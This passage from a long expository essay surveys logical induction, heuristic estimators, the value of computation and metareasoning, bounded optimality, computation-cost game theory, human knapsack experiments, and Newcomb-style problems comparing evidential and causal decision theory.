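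The price of each sentence converges to a limit. If it kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limits are also coherent. Provable sentences get 1, refutable ones get 0, and the limits for incompatible sentences add up as the probability axioms require. This doesn't contradict the proof that no program can calculate coherent credences, because the limits are only limit-computable, like the credences that Mercier and colleagues dismissed as useless to finite beings.

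Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement by itself. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an agent could get every provable sentence right in the limit by assigning it probability 0 until a proof appears and 1 afterwards. A logical inductor has the advantage of learning patterns before the proofs appear.

If Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price fell towards 0 instead. A trader could buy one share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, another for 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than a dollar in total, yet in some plausible world the sentence is true and all the trader's shares pay out.

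If a program runs forever but Peano arithmetic can't prove that it does, the agent never becomes certain that the program won't stop. Gaifman and Snir's third axiom would have required certainty. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the agent's credence on day n that the program stops within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n increases. This seems to be enough for practical purposes.

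The agent also learns how sentences relate to one another. In the earlier example, it may have no idea whether the slow program will output 0, 1 or 2 on a given input, but its credences in the three outputs will come to add up to about 1. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three sentences together.

When a list of sentences looks random, the agent learns how often they are true. Suppose one tenth of the sentences are true in the long run, and no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite part of the list with a different proportion. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to sentences saying that a certain decimal digit of pi is 7. For day n, they take the digit at a position given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that traders can't calculate the digits in time, as they could if the sentence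 were about the nth digit. If the chosen digits are that hard to predict, the agent's credence approaches 10%. For binary digits it would approach one half, so the agent would learn to prefer a sure 0.6.

Sensible credences can produce a bad track record. Suppose one remote digit of pi determines whether the next million sentences on a list are all true or all false, another digit does the same for the next ten million, and so on. A credence of one half is sensible for each sentence, and a stronger version of the theorem shows that the agent will learn to assign it. But after a million true sentences in a row, an agent that gave each of them 50% looks badly calibrated. The theorem on calibration allows for this. Among sentences priced near 80%, for example, it requires the proportion that are true to be about 80% if that proportion settles down, and otherwise to keep returning to about 80%.

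### Prices that refer to themselves

Because the market is computable, sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices, and the agent learns to judge these sentences correctly. For large n, if the price of φₙ on day n is comfortably above 0.7, the agent's credence that day in "the price of φₙ is above 0.7" is close to 1.

A sentence can refer to its own price, as in "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". At 60 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, so traders should buy. At 90 cents, it is false and a share is worth nothing, so they should sell. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, there would be no price at which they didn't trade. With continuous strategies, the amount they buy must pass through zero before they start selling, so there is always such a price.

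Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of these sentences approaches 80 cents as n grows. Each sentence is true if its price that day is below 80 cents and false otherwise, but no efficient trader can profit from predicting which. If the price were predictably below 80 cents, traders would buy and push it up. The proportion of these sentences that are true also keeps returning to about 80%.

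This avoids the contradiction, but the agent ends day n with a credence of about 0.8 in a sentence that anyone could settle by reading the exact price. It has reasonable credences about itself only because the traders cannot react to arbitrarily small differences in price.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its later credences. Its price for a sentence today is close to the price it expects on any later day, so it doesn't predict that it will change its mind in a particular direction. If it supposes that its later credence in a sentence will be above 95%, its present credence given that supposition is at least about 95%. There is an exception for paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own later price is below 50 cents. If the agent supposes that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false under that supposition, and the agent learns to give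 it a credence near 0. If it supposes only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, its credence is about one half.

### No guarantee for any single question

No program can compute how long a logical inductor will take to price a provable sentence close to 1. Suppose one could, so that for every provable sentence φ and every margin ε it gave a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then test any sentence φ by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and one for a margin ε and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, the limit of its price is below 1, so the second succeeds. This would sort provable sentences from unprovable ones, which no program can do.

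The criterion allows any finite number of mistakes, so it also doesn't constrain the price of a particular conjecture next week. That seems the most serious limitation of the theory, because people usually want to know about a particular conjecture. The agent can't concentrate on one either, because nothing in the algorithm steers it towards the sentences that matter for a decision, as Garrabrant and colleagues note. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that how the prices change is not very transparent.

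"Logical Induction" claims only a weak solution to the problem of Mercury's orbit. Over time, a logical inductor finds new patterns in old data and gives them weight. But it finds them by trying every efficient strategy in turn, which tells us little about how Einstein came up with his theory.

### Two obstacles to acting on the prices

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical induction when one program interacts with another. A program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate has no basis for deciding until it finds a proof. A logical inductor could give it a credence in the other's cooperation while it searches.

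To choose an action, though, an agent must also consider what would happen if it did something it won't do. When the agent is a deterministic program, "this program takes the other action" is a false mathematical statement, and it isn't clear what would follow if it were true. For example, a mathematician in 1993 could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but since the proof in 1994 we know that every statement formally follows from its falsehood. A logical inductor's credence that the theorem is false converges to 0, so its credences conditional on the theorem being false aren't guaranteed to be reasonable.

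Scott Garrabrant described two resulting difficulties in a 2017 post, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. One is that an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 each day. It uses that day's prices to calculate the expected payoff of each action, conditional on taking it, and picks the action with the higher one. Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors, this agent takes the $5 every day.

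For example, suppose the price of "the agent takes the $10" is 0.001 and the price of "the agent takes the $10 and receives $10" is 0.0001. The credence that the agent would receive the $10 if it took it is then 0.0001 / 0.001, or 10%. The two sentences are equivalent, so a trader can profit from the difference, but only by 0.0009 per pair of shares. If both prices shrink quickly enough from day to day, a trader with limited funds can make only a limited total profit, so the mistake can continue without violating the criterion. The agent could sometimes choose at random, but that costs money, and people may respond differently to a random choice than to a deliberate one. Oesterheld and colleagues later tried a different approach, in which hypotheses bid in an auction to control the agent's choice.

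The other obstacle is that an agent may do better by sticking to a plan it would have made before finishing a calculation. Suppose a reliable predictor calculates a remote digit of pi. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is even, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 in the odd case. If the agent starts with a credence of one half that the digit is even, planning to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the agent learns that the digit is odd, paying looks like losing $100.

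If the bet is on an ordinary coin toss, the agent could go back to its credences before the toss and follow the plan that was best according to them. It isn't clear which day's credences to use when the bet is on a calculation. Early prices are a poor basis for a plan because they can be almost anything, and later prices, though better informed, may already reflect the digit.

### Estimates from explicit arguments

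A logical inductor learns from a long series of similar sentences, but mathematicians often estimate a single quantity by an informal argument, without such a series. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether an algorithm could do the same. Such an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, would take a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it and return an estimate. Its basic rule would be to treat quantities as independent until an argument shows that they are connected. Terence Tao had stated much the same principle in 2012 and used it to argue informally for the ABC conjecture in number theory.

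A good example is the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) below a million. The chance that a number near n is prime is about 1/ln n. If we assume that whether n is prime is independent of whether n + 2 is prime, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln n)². Adding this up for all n below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

But n and n + 2 are not independent. If n is odd, so is n + 2, so the chance that both are odd is 1/2, not 1/4. This doubles the estimate to about 12,500. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Independence gives a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that 3 divides neither number, but the real chance is 1/3, so we multiply by 3/4 and get about 9,370. Making the same correction for every larger prime, as Hardy and J. E. Littlewood did in the 1920s, brings the estimate to about 8,250, compared with the true number of 8,169.

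The correction for odd numbers is valid, but it changes an estimate that is 24% too low into one that is 53% too high. Somebody who wanted a large answer could use this correction and leave out any others. The main open problem for Christiano and colleagues is whether any estimator can accept the good arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. They listed coherence conditions that a good estimator should satisfy and found that no existing candidate satisfied them all. As a simpler starting point, they proposed estimating how often a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates outputs "true" on random inputs.

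*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If, after the correction for odd numbers, it predicts that the remaining corrections will probably lower the estimate, it should lower the estimate immediately. This closely resembles the theorem that a logical inductor's price today is close to the price it expects later. That theorem follows from the logical induction criterion, which a known algorithm meets, but no algorithm is yet known to meet the condition for heuristic estimators.

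## Deciding when computation is worth its cost

Unlike a logical inductor, an agent with limited time must choose what to think about and when to stop. I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that such an agent should follow what he called type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, 1995, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*).

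The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's final choice minus the cost of the computation. In the bet on a digit of pi, an agent with a credence of one half that the digit is 1 would take the sure 0.6. If it calculates the digit first, it has an even chance of finding a 1 and collecting 1, and otherwise it takes the 0.6. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The calculation adds 0.2, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than that. Calculating the tenth digit costs much less than 0.2, but calculating the 10^100th costs more.

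If p is the agent's credence that the digit is 1, the gain is 0.4p when p is below 0.6 and 0.6(1 − p) when p is above 0.6. The gain is largest, at 0.24, when p is 0.6 and the agent is indifferent between the two options. At a credence of 0.99 it is only 0.006, because the answer would rarely change the choice. The gain is always zero for a logically omniscient agent, because it already knows the digit.

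The arithmetic is the same as for the radio report in the bus example. Ronald Howard published a theory of the value of information in 1966, and James Matheson applied it to computation two years later, according to *Selecting Computations* (Tolpin, Shimony and colleagues, 2012).

### Thinking as a series of decisions

A long calculation has many steps, and the agent can stop after any of them. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated the choice of steps as a decision problem in its own right, in work that began in the late 1980s. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, give a modern version. The agent's situation is its current set of credences, b. It can stop and take the act that looks best, which has expected utility U(b). Or it can carry out a computation c, which has a cost and leads to new credences b′ that the agent can't foresee exactly. The best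 it can expect to achieve from b is

V(b) = the larger of U(b) and E[V(b′)] − cost(c), using the best available c.

The value of computation c is E[V(b′)] − cost(c) − U(b). The agent should run the computation with the highest value, and stop when none has a positive value.

In one of their test problems, an agent predicts whether a share price will go up or down. It wins 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Each step of thinking produces one sign, pointing up or down. Suppose the agent starts with no opinion, and that after u up signs and d down signs, its credence that the price will go up is (u + 1)/(u + d + 2), which is also its credence that the next sign will point up. After one up sign, this credence is 2/3, so predicting "up" has an expected value of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

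A second sign will agree with the first with probability 2/3, in which case the credence rises to 3/4 and the value of the prediction to 1/2. With probability 1/3 it will disagree, and the prediction will be worth nothing. The expected value of the prediction is still 1/3, so the second sign by itself adds nothing.

But the agent could look for a third sign whenever the second disagrees with the first. The third sign breaks the tie and makes the prediction worth 1/5. The expected value becomes 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/5 = 0.4. This plan takes an average of one and a third extra signs and is worthwhile if each sign costs less than 0.05.

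### The regress

To use the formula for V(b), the agent has to consider every order in which it could carry out its computations and every result they might have. This also takes time, and deciding whether to do it takes more time, which is the regress Savage suspected. Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem.

In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) proved results about how hard it is to make such choices. Metareasoning is reasoning about what to reason about. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If P ≠ NP, NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms.

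In one of their examples, a newspaper company has from midnight until 5 a.m. to plan its delivery routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much money each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save 2.5 by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six, it should abandon that schedule and spend all its time on the third city, which saves 4. Finding the best way to divide time between problems is NP-hard, even for a company that can predict the results perfectly. It becomes easy if each extra hour on a problem achieves less than the hour before, but many algorithms start with a set-up phase that achieves nothing.

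Choosing which options to examine is also hard. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a robot can dig for gold at one site, silver at another or copper at a third, and has time for only two tests. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, the only thing that would be better, and otherwise it should test for copper. They proved that choosing the first test is NP-hard, even if each option allows just one test and can only turn out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. If a robot has to work out what sort of place it is in, using tests with unpredictable answers, choosing the tests can be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

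These results concern the worst case. Conitzer and Sandholm recommend looking for approximations and for special cases that can be solved quickly, and they did not intend the results as an argument against metareasoning. They also mention adding another level of reasoning to control the metareasoning, but that level would itself require computation, so at some point an agent has to follow a rule without first calculating whether it is worth following.

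Russell and Wefald used a simple rule that values each computation as if it were the last one before acting. The rule takes little computation, but it often stops too soon. In the share example, it stops after one sign, however little the second would cost. Callaway and colleagues trained a better rule. The gain from thinking usually lies between the gain from one more computation and the gain from learning everything at once, so their rule takes a weighted average of the two and subtracts a multiple of the cost. They found good weights by trial and error. With at most 29 steps of thinking about the share price, their rule earned at most 5.19% less than the best possible one. Where taking more than one step was worthwhile, it earned 20.3% more on average than the rule that looks only one step ahead.

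The training took 500 rounds of 2,500 practice decisions each. That much computation may be worthwhile for an agent that faces the same kind of decision thousands of times, but it wouldn't be for a single choice.

The economist Herbert Simon proposed instead that an agent stop at the first option that is good enough. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which the agent draws options at random, favouring those it expects to be good, and accepts each with a probability that rises with its utility. A single parameter controls how demanding the agent is. The length of the search depends on this parameter and on how common good options are, but not on the total number of options, so the method can handle millions of them. Someone still has to set the parameter, and the best setting depends on how much computation it takes to keep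 looking.

### Judging whole programs

Russell and Subramanian proposed to rate programs instead of individual computations. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better. In symbols, its program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all programs l that machine M can run,

where V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of running l on M across a range of situations **E**, weighted by their probabilities. This needs no separate price for thinking, because a program that thinks for too long acts too late and scores badly. For example, a chess program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it would lose on time.

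Suppose an agent has three rules for answering a question. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline will arrive at a random moment in the next ten seconds, and the agent must then give the best answer it has. If it runs only the 7-second rule, it finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected score is 0.21. If it runs the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule, it scores 0.2 when the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and 0.5 when it falls later. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the 5-second rule alone also gives 0.25, and no program built from these rules does better.

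Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads the addresses on letters and must finish each one before the next arrives. When six letters arrived per minute on average, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network.

A bounded-optimal agent avoids the regress because it just runs its program. But someone has to find that program, which may be much harder than making the decisions the program will make. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the utility function defines a problem for the agent's designer, and that they are not yet ready to announce the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory.

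The objection is right that the work has moved to the designer, but this is still an improvement when the agent will use its program many times, since the designer has to find it only once. The definition doesn't help with a single decision. If **E** contains only the bet on the 10^100th digit of pi, the best program immediately picks the right option without calculating anything. Such a program exists because there are only two options, but the designer would have to know the digit to recognise it. So the theory makes the agent realistic by assuming that the designer is logically omniscient.

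Russell and Subramanian thought their strict standard would be hard to reach for larger classes of programs, so they also defined a looser one. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a constant k such that, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine. This must hold in every situation above a certain level of complexity. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors when comparing the running times of algorithms.

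This looser standard lets a designer build a program without knowing the deadline. The designer takes the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and has the agent run them in turn. To match a rival built for a deadline of t seconds, the agent must finish the first program whose deadline is at least t. That deadline is less than 2t, and all the deadlines up to and including it add up to less than 4t, so a machine four times faster finishes within t seconds. With the three rules above, the faster machine has the answer worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds.

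The designer still has to find a good program for each fixed deadline. If there is no deadline but an answer loses value with every second of delay, somebody also has to tell the agent how good an answer to wait for. The definition allows k to be any number, so a program could meet it and still be far too slow to use.

### Choosing a machine and paying for it

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) count the effort of thinking against a player's payoff in a game. Each player chooses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer running a particular program. The player's utility depends on what all the machines do and on how complex they are. Complexity can mean running time, memory, the size of the program or the difficulty of finding it.

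In Halpern and Pass's opening example, a player sees a long odd number and must say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. According to standard game theory, the player should always work out the answer, however long the number is. In Halpern and Pass's model, the player should decline once the calculation costs more than the extra dollar it would earn. Guessing is better than declining only if the player is more than 99.9% sure of being right.

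The pi problem comes up here too. If the player chooses a machine after seeing the number, the best choice is one that prints the right answer at once. Halpern and Pass avoid this by having the player choose the machine before seeing the number. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) allows mathematically impossible states, much as Garber did, such as one in which a composite number is prime. The agent can then be unsure whether a number is prime and how long a program will run, but the model does not determine what the agent's credences should be.

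Another of their examples shows how a fact can be valuable to an agent even if it contains no information about what the agent wants to know. A secret number between 1 and 1,000, worth $1,000,000 to the agent, is in a safe that opens with a 40-digit binary combination. Each attempt to open the safe costs a hundredth of a cent. Somebody offers to reveal the first 20 digits. They have no bearing on which number is in the safe, so the usual calculation gives them no value. But without them, the agent would need an average of about 550 billion attempts, costing about $55 million, so it wouldn't try. With them, it would need an average of about 520,000 attempts, costing $52, so the digits are worth almost the full $1,000,000.

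The same approach can explain some apparent biases. If reading evidence takes effort, a sensible agent stops once another item is unlikely to be worth the effort. Two people with slightly different initial opinions might then start reading the same articles in the same order and come to opposite conclusions, because one was convinced early and stopped.

Halpern and Pass leave the regress unsolved. They state that their model ignores the computation players need to work out which machine is best, and that it suits players with enough experience to know. They also point out that any computable strategy is optimal under some choice of computation costs. Explaining a strategy by these costs is therefore only as convincing as the independent evidence for them.

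A game can also lose its equilibrium when computation reduces the players' payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Suppose we subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a machine that always plays the same move, and 2 for using one that randomises. Against any given opponent, some single move does at least as well as any random mixture before the penalty, and its penalty is smaller, so neither player will randomise. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them can gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium. Nash's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that players can randomise without a penalty.

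Halpern and Pass show that the equilibrium can disappear even when there is no penalty for using randomness itself. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty and later ones do. A machine that tosses a fair coin a limited number of times can't produce a probability of exactly one third, because it can produce only multiples of some power of one half. The players can get so close to one third that neither has much to gain by changing strategy, which seems good enough in practice. But equilibrium play in repeated games of this kind requires an amount of randomness proportional to the number of rounds, according to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015).

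In other games, computation costs create an equilibrium that players prefer. If two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a known number of rounds, standard theory tells them to defect throughout. Each should defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. "Tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player facing tit for tat can do better by defecting in the last round, but this requires counting the rounds. In Halpern and Pass's version, defecting raises the last round's payoff from 3 to 5. If players value each round 1% less than the one before, the extra 2 points after 1,000 rounds are worth less than 0.0001 points at the start. Even a tiny cost for memory outweighs that gain, so it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit for tat.

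### How people handle hard choices

A person who was rational in Good's sense would look for better options until the search no longer seemed worth the effort. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) tested 20 people aged 18 to 30 on the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general. Each person tried eight such problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt, while a computer added up the values and weights. Their pay, at most $4 per attempt, was proportional to the value they reached.

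They found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, compared with about 10% for someone trying sets at random. Their sets were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 85.3% for a randomly filled knapsack.

The obvious method is to keep adding the item with the highest value for its weight. Murawski and Bossaerts measured a problem's difficulty by the smallest number of items one must choose in some other way before this method completes the best set. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) reports that about 77% of participants succeeded when this number was zero, and about 7% when it was four. An earlier study, in which 124 people attempted the same problems, also found that success fell as the number rose.

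The participants spent almost three minutes on an attempt, most of it after the average gain from further search had dropped to zero. Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that people do not weigh marginal gains against marginal effort. The last 2.6% of the value was worth only about ten cents, which supports their conclusion. But the participants could do nothing else during an attempt, so they may have lost little by continuing. They also could not know that further search had stopped helping. Many did not even recognise the best set when they had it, since 31.2% of those who found it on their first attempt missed it on their second. A later experiment, *Not so smart?*, gave people the same eight problems and found that "smart" drugs increased their effort but lowered its quality.

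Savage's theory requires people to be able to rank all their options. Bossaerts and colleagues use these results to argue that this is impossible when finding the best option is intractable. They reject the common defence that people merely act as if they maximised expected utility, because anyone who reliably acted that way would be solving the intractable problem by some means. This seems a good answer to the claim that the theory describes what people do. However, the experiment provides little evidence about NP-hardness, which concerns how difficulty grows with the size of a problem. Ten items have only 1,024 subsets, so an ordinary computer would solve such a problem instantly.

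They also argue that Bayesian learning can be inefficient. One of their problems has 82 ways to fill the knapsack. Listing them all takes 82 steps, while someone drawing them at random would need about 245 draws to be 95% sure of seeing the best one. (They say 400, but a 1 in 82 chance per draw gives 245.) This objection is weaker, because Savage's theory doesn't require an agent to sample at random. Choosing between sampling and listing is a decision about computation, and his theory doesn't cover such decisions.

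### The cost of applying Bayes' rule

In the bus example, the agent knew how often the radio warns of delays in heavy and in light traffic. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, notes that people often know how a signal is produced but not how likely it is. For example, an investor may understand how a firm's accounting and auditing produce its published report. Liu represents such a process by a program that takes the true state and a string of random bits and outputs a signal. The agent knows the program, sees the signal and must choose an act. The probability of the signal in a given state is the fraction of random strings that produce it. Even with only 300 bits, there are far too many strings to check.

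Liu proved that unless one act is best in every state, no fast algorithm can always find the act with the highest expected utility, even if there are only two possible signals. The proof assumes that P is not equal to PP, which means, roughly, that no fast algorithm can tell whether most strings make a given program output 1. For example, suppose someone deciding whether to take the bus needs to know whether their credence in heavy traffic is above or below two thirds. Liu shows how to construct a radio station whose warning puts that credence just above two thirds if most strings make the program output 1, and just below if they don't.

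Settling for a reasonably good act doesn't help much if it has to be reasonably good after every signal. If we add 3 to each payoff in the bus table to make them all positive, the bus is worth 1 in heavy traffic and 4 in light traffic, and walking is worth 2 in either. Someone who ignores the radio and always walks gets at least half the best possible payoff, and someone who tosses a coin between the two gets at least three quarters on average. Liu proved that if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than half without randomising. With randomising, the limit is three quarters, under a similar assumption.

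The agent can do much better if it only needs to choose well on average and there are few possible signals. It can run the program many times for each state, count how often each signal appears, and use these frequencies in Bayes' rule. The number of runs it needs is roughly proportional to the number of possible signals, so this is easy with a radio station that either gives a warning or doesn't. The agent may misjudge a signal that almost never occurs, but that has little effect on its average payoff. Liu proved, under an assumption behind several cryptographic systems, that no fast method can always improve on ignoring the signal if the number of possible signals grows exponentially with the size of the program.

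All these results are about the worst case, and many real signals are easy to interpret. But Liu suggests that someone who designs signals might deliberately make them hard to interpret. It is an open question whether a designer could do this without changing the information the signals carry.

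## Choices that other agents predict or mirror

Even an agent with unlimited computing power may get no clear advice from the standard theory if someone has already predicted what it will do. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

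| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column. But if we use "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as the two states instead, neither choice is better in both.

| | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
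| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The first state now has a probability of 0.99 whatever the agent does. Taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Savage's theory doesn't determine which table to use, because it requires states that are both causally and probabilistically independent of the act, and neither table has them. In the first table, the act doesn't affect the state but is strong evidence about it. The states in the second table are probabilistically independent of the act, but the act helps bring them about, since the agent's choice makes the prediction right or wrong.

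### Two formulas for expected utility

Evidential decision theory values an option by what one should expect on learning that one chose it:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all the outcomes o.

This gives $990,000 against $11,000, so an evidential reasoner takes only box B. Causal decision theory values an option by what choosing it would cause:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o).

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes and effects by a diagram with arrows. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's character to its choice and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box B. The agent's choice is therefore evidence about its character, and so about the box. To work out the effects of do(a), we delete the arrows that lead into the choice, set the choice to a, and recalculate only what the choice causes, directly or indirectly.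 The choice doesn't cause the contents of box B, so the agent's credence p that the box is full is the same for both options. Taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so a causal reasoner takes both.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* illustrates the difference with two sentences about President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is clearly true, because we know somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is much more doubtful. Evidential decision theory uses the first kind of "if", and causal decision theory uses the second.

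The theories agree when an act is evidence only about the things it causes, as with ordinary decisions about buses. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that the theories can disagree even when the predictor is not much better than chance, if the stakes are high enough. With the amounts above, an evidential reasoner takes only box B if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

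The usual argument for taking only box B is that people who do so get rich. Causal theorists such as James Joyce answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. They argue that nobody can change what is in the box, so a person who leaves $1,000 behind has lost $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems are unfair in this way. For example, a predictor could reward only people who always pick the first option in alphabetical order, which would not make alphabetical order a good way to choose. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor pays for a particular choice, however the agent arrives at it, and any agent can make that choice.

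They add that a causal reasoner would choose, before the prediction, to bind itself to taking only one box. This is awkward for causal theorists but not inconsistent, because binding oneself beforehand causes the predictor to fill the box, while leaving $1,000 behind after the prediction has no effect on what the box contains.

### Twins and friends

David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma raises the same issue if the other suspect is a copy of the agent that reasons the same way. A causal reasoner calculates that defecting is worth 1 more whatever the copy does, so both defect and each gets 1. An evidential reasoner cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice, which would give it 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

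An evidential reasoner cooperates even with an imperfect copy if the probability q that both make the same choice is above three quarters. Cooperating is worth 2q, and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q.

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter sent 20 friends a larger version of the game, in a letter reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). Each friend had to answer "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect) without consulting anyone, and the answer counted as that person's move against each of the other 19. Everyone would get $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected, but each person would get more by defecting, whatever the others did. In a simplified version, cooperating gives each of the other 19 people $2 and defecting gives oneself $5, so each person gets $38 if they all cooperate and $5 if they all defect.

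Hofstadter thought his friends should cooperate. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 if they divide 507 by 13, although neither influences the other. If reason alone also determines the answer to his letter, 20 rational people will all give the same answer. Each is then choosing between $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect.

Of the first seven friends whose answers he describes, five defected. Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep over it and concluded that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Chris Morgan tossed a coin, and the result was to cooperate.

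The replies count against Hofstadter's assumption that everybody would reason alike, but a person could have good evidential grounds for cooperating without assuming that. In the simplified version, a person who cooperates gives up $5 and can receive up to $38 from the others. Cooperating is worthwhile if one's credence that each of the others will cooperate is at least 5/38, or about 13 percentage points, higher given that one cooperates than given that one defects. It is unclear whether a single choice is that much evidence about what 19 friends will do.

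### Buying a box that is probably empty

A causal reasoner does worse than others in Newcomb's problem but still leaves with at least $1,000. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) devised a problem in which a causal reasoner chooses a purchase that loses money on average. A seller offers him two boxes at $1 each, and he can buy one or neither. The day before, she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

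An evidential reasoner buys nothing, because if he buys a box, it contains the $3 with a probability of only 0.25. The box is then worth $0.75 on average, so he would expect to lose $0.25.

A causal reasoner cannot affect what is in the boxes, so he uses the credences he had before considering his own choice. Let p₁ be his credence that she predicted he would buy the first box, p₂ the second box, and p₀ neither. His credence that there is money in the first box is p₀ + p₂, and for the second box it is p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two credences add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. He therefore values that box at $1.50 or more, and he buys a box. Once he has paid, he too thinks the box is probably empty, so his choice undermines itself.

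The seller can also make the buyer's loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he can. On Monday he evaluates that purchase as an outsider would and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this a genuine Dutch book because the seller does not need to know more than the buyer. Someone else could make the prediction and fill the boxes, and she could sell them without looking inside.

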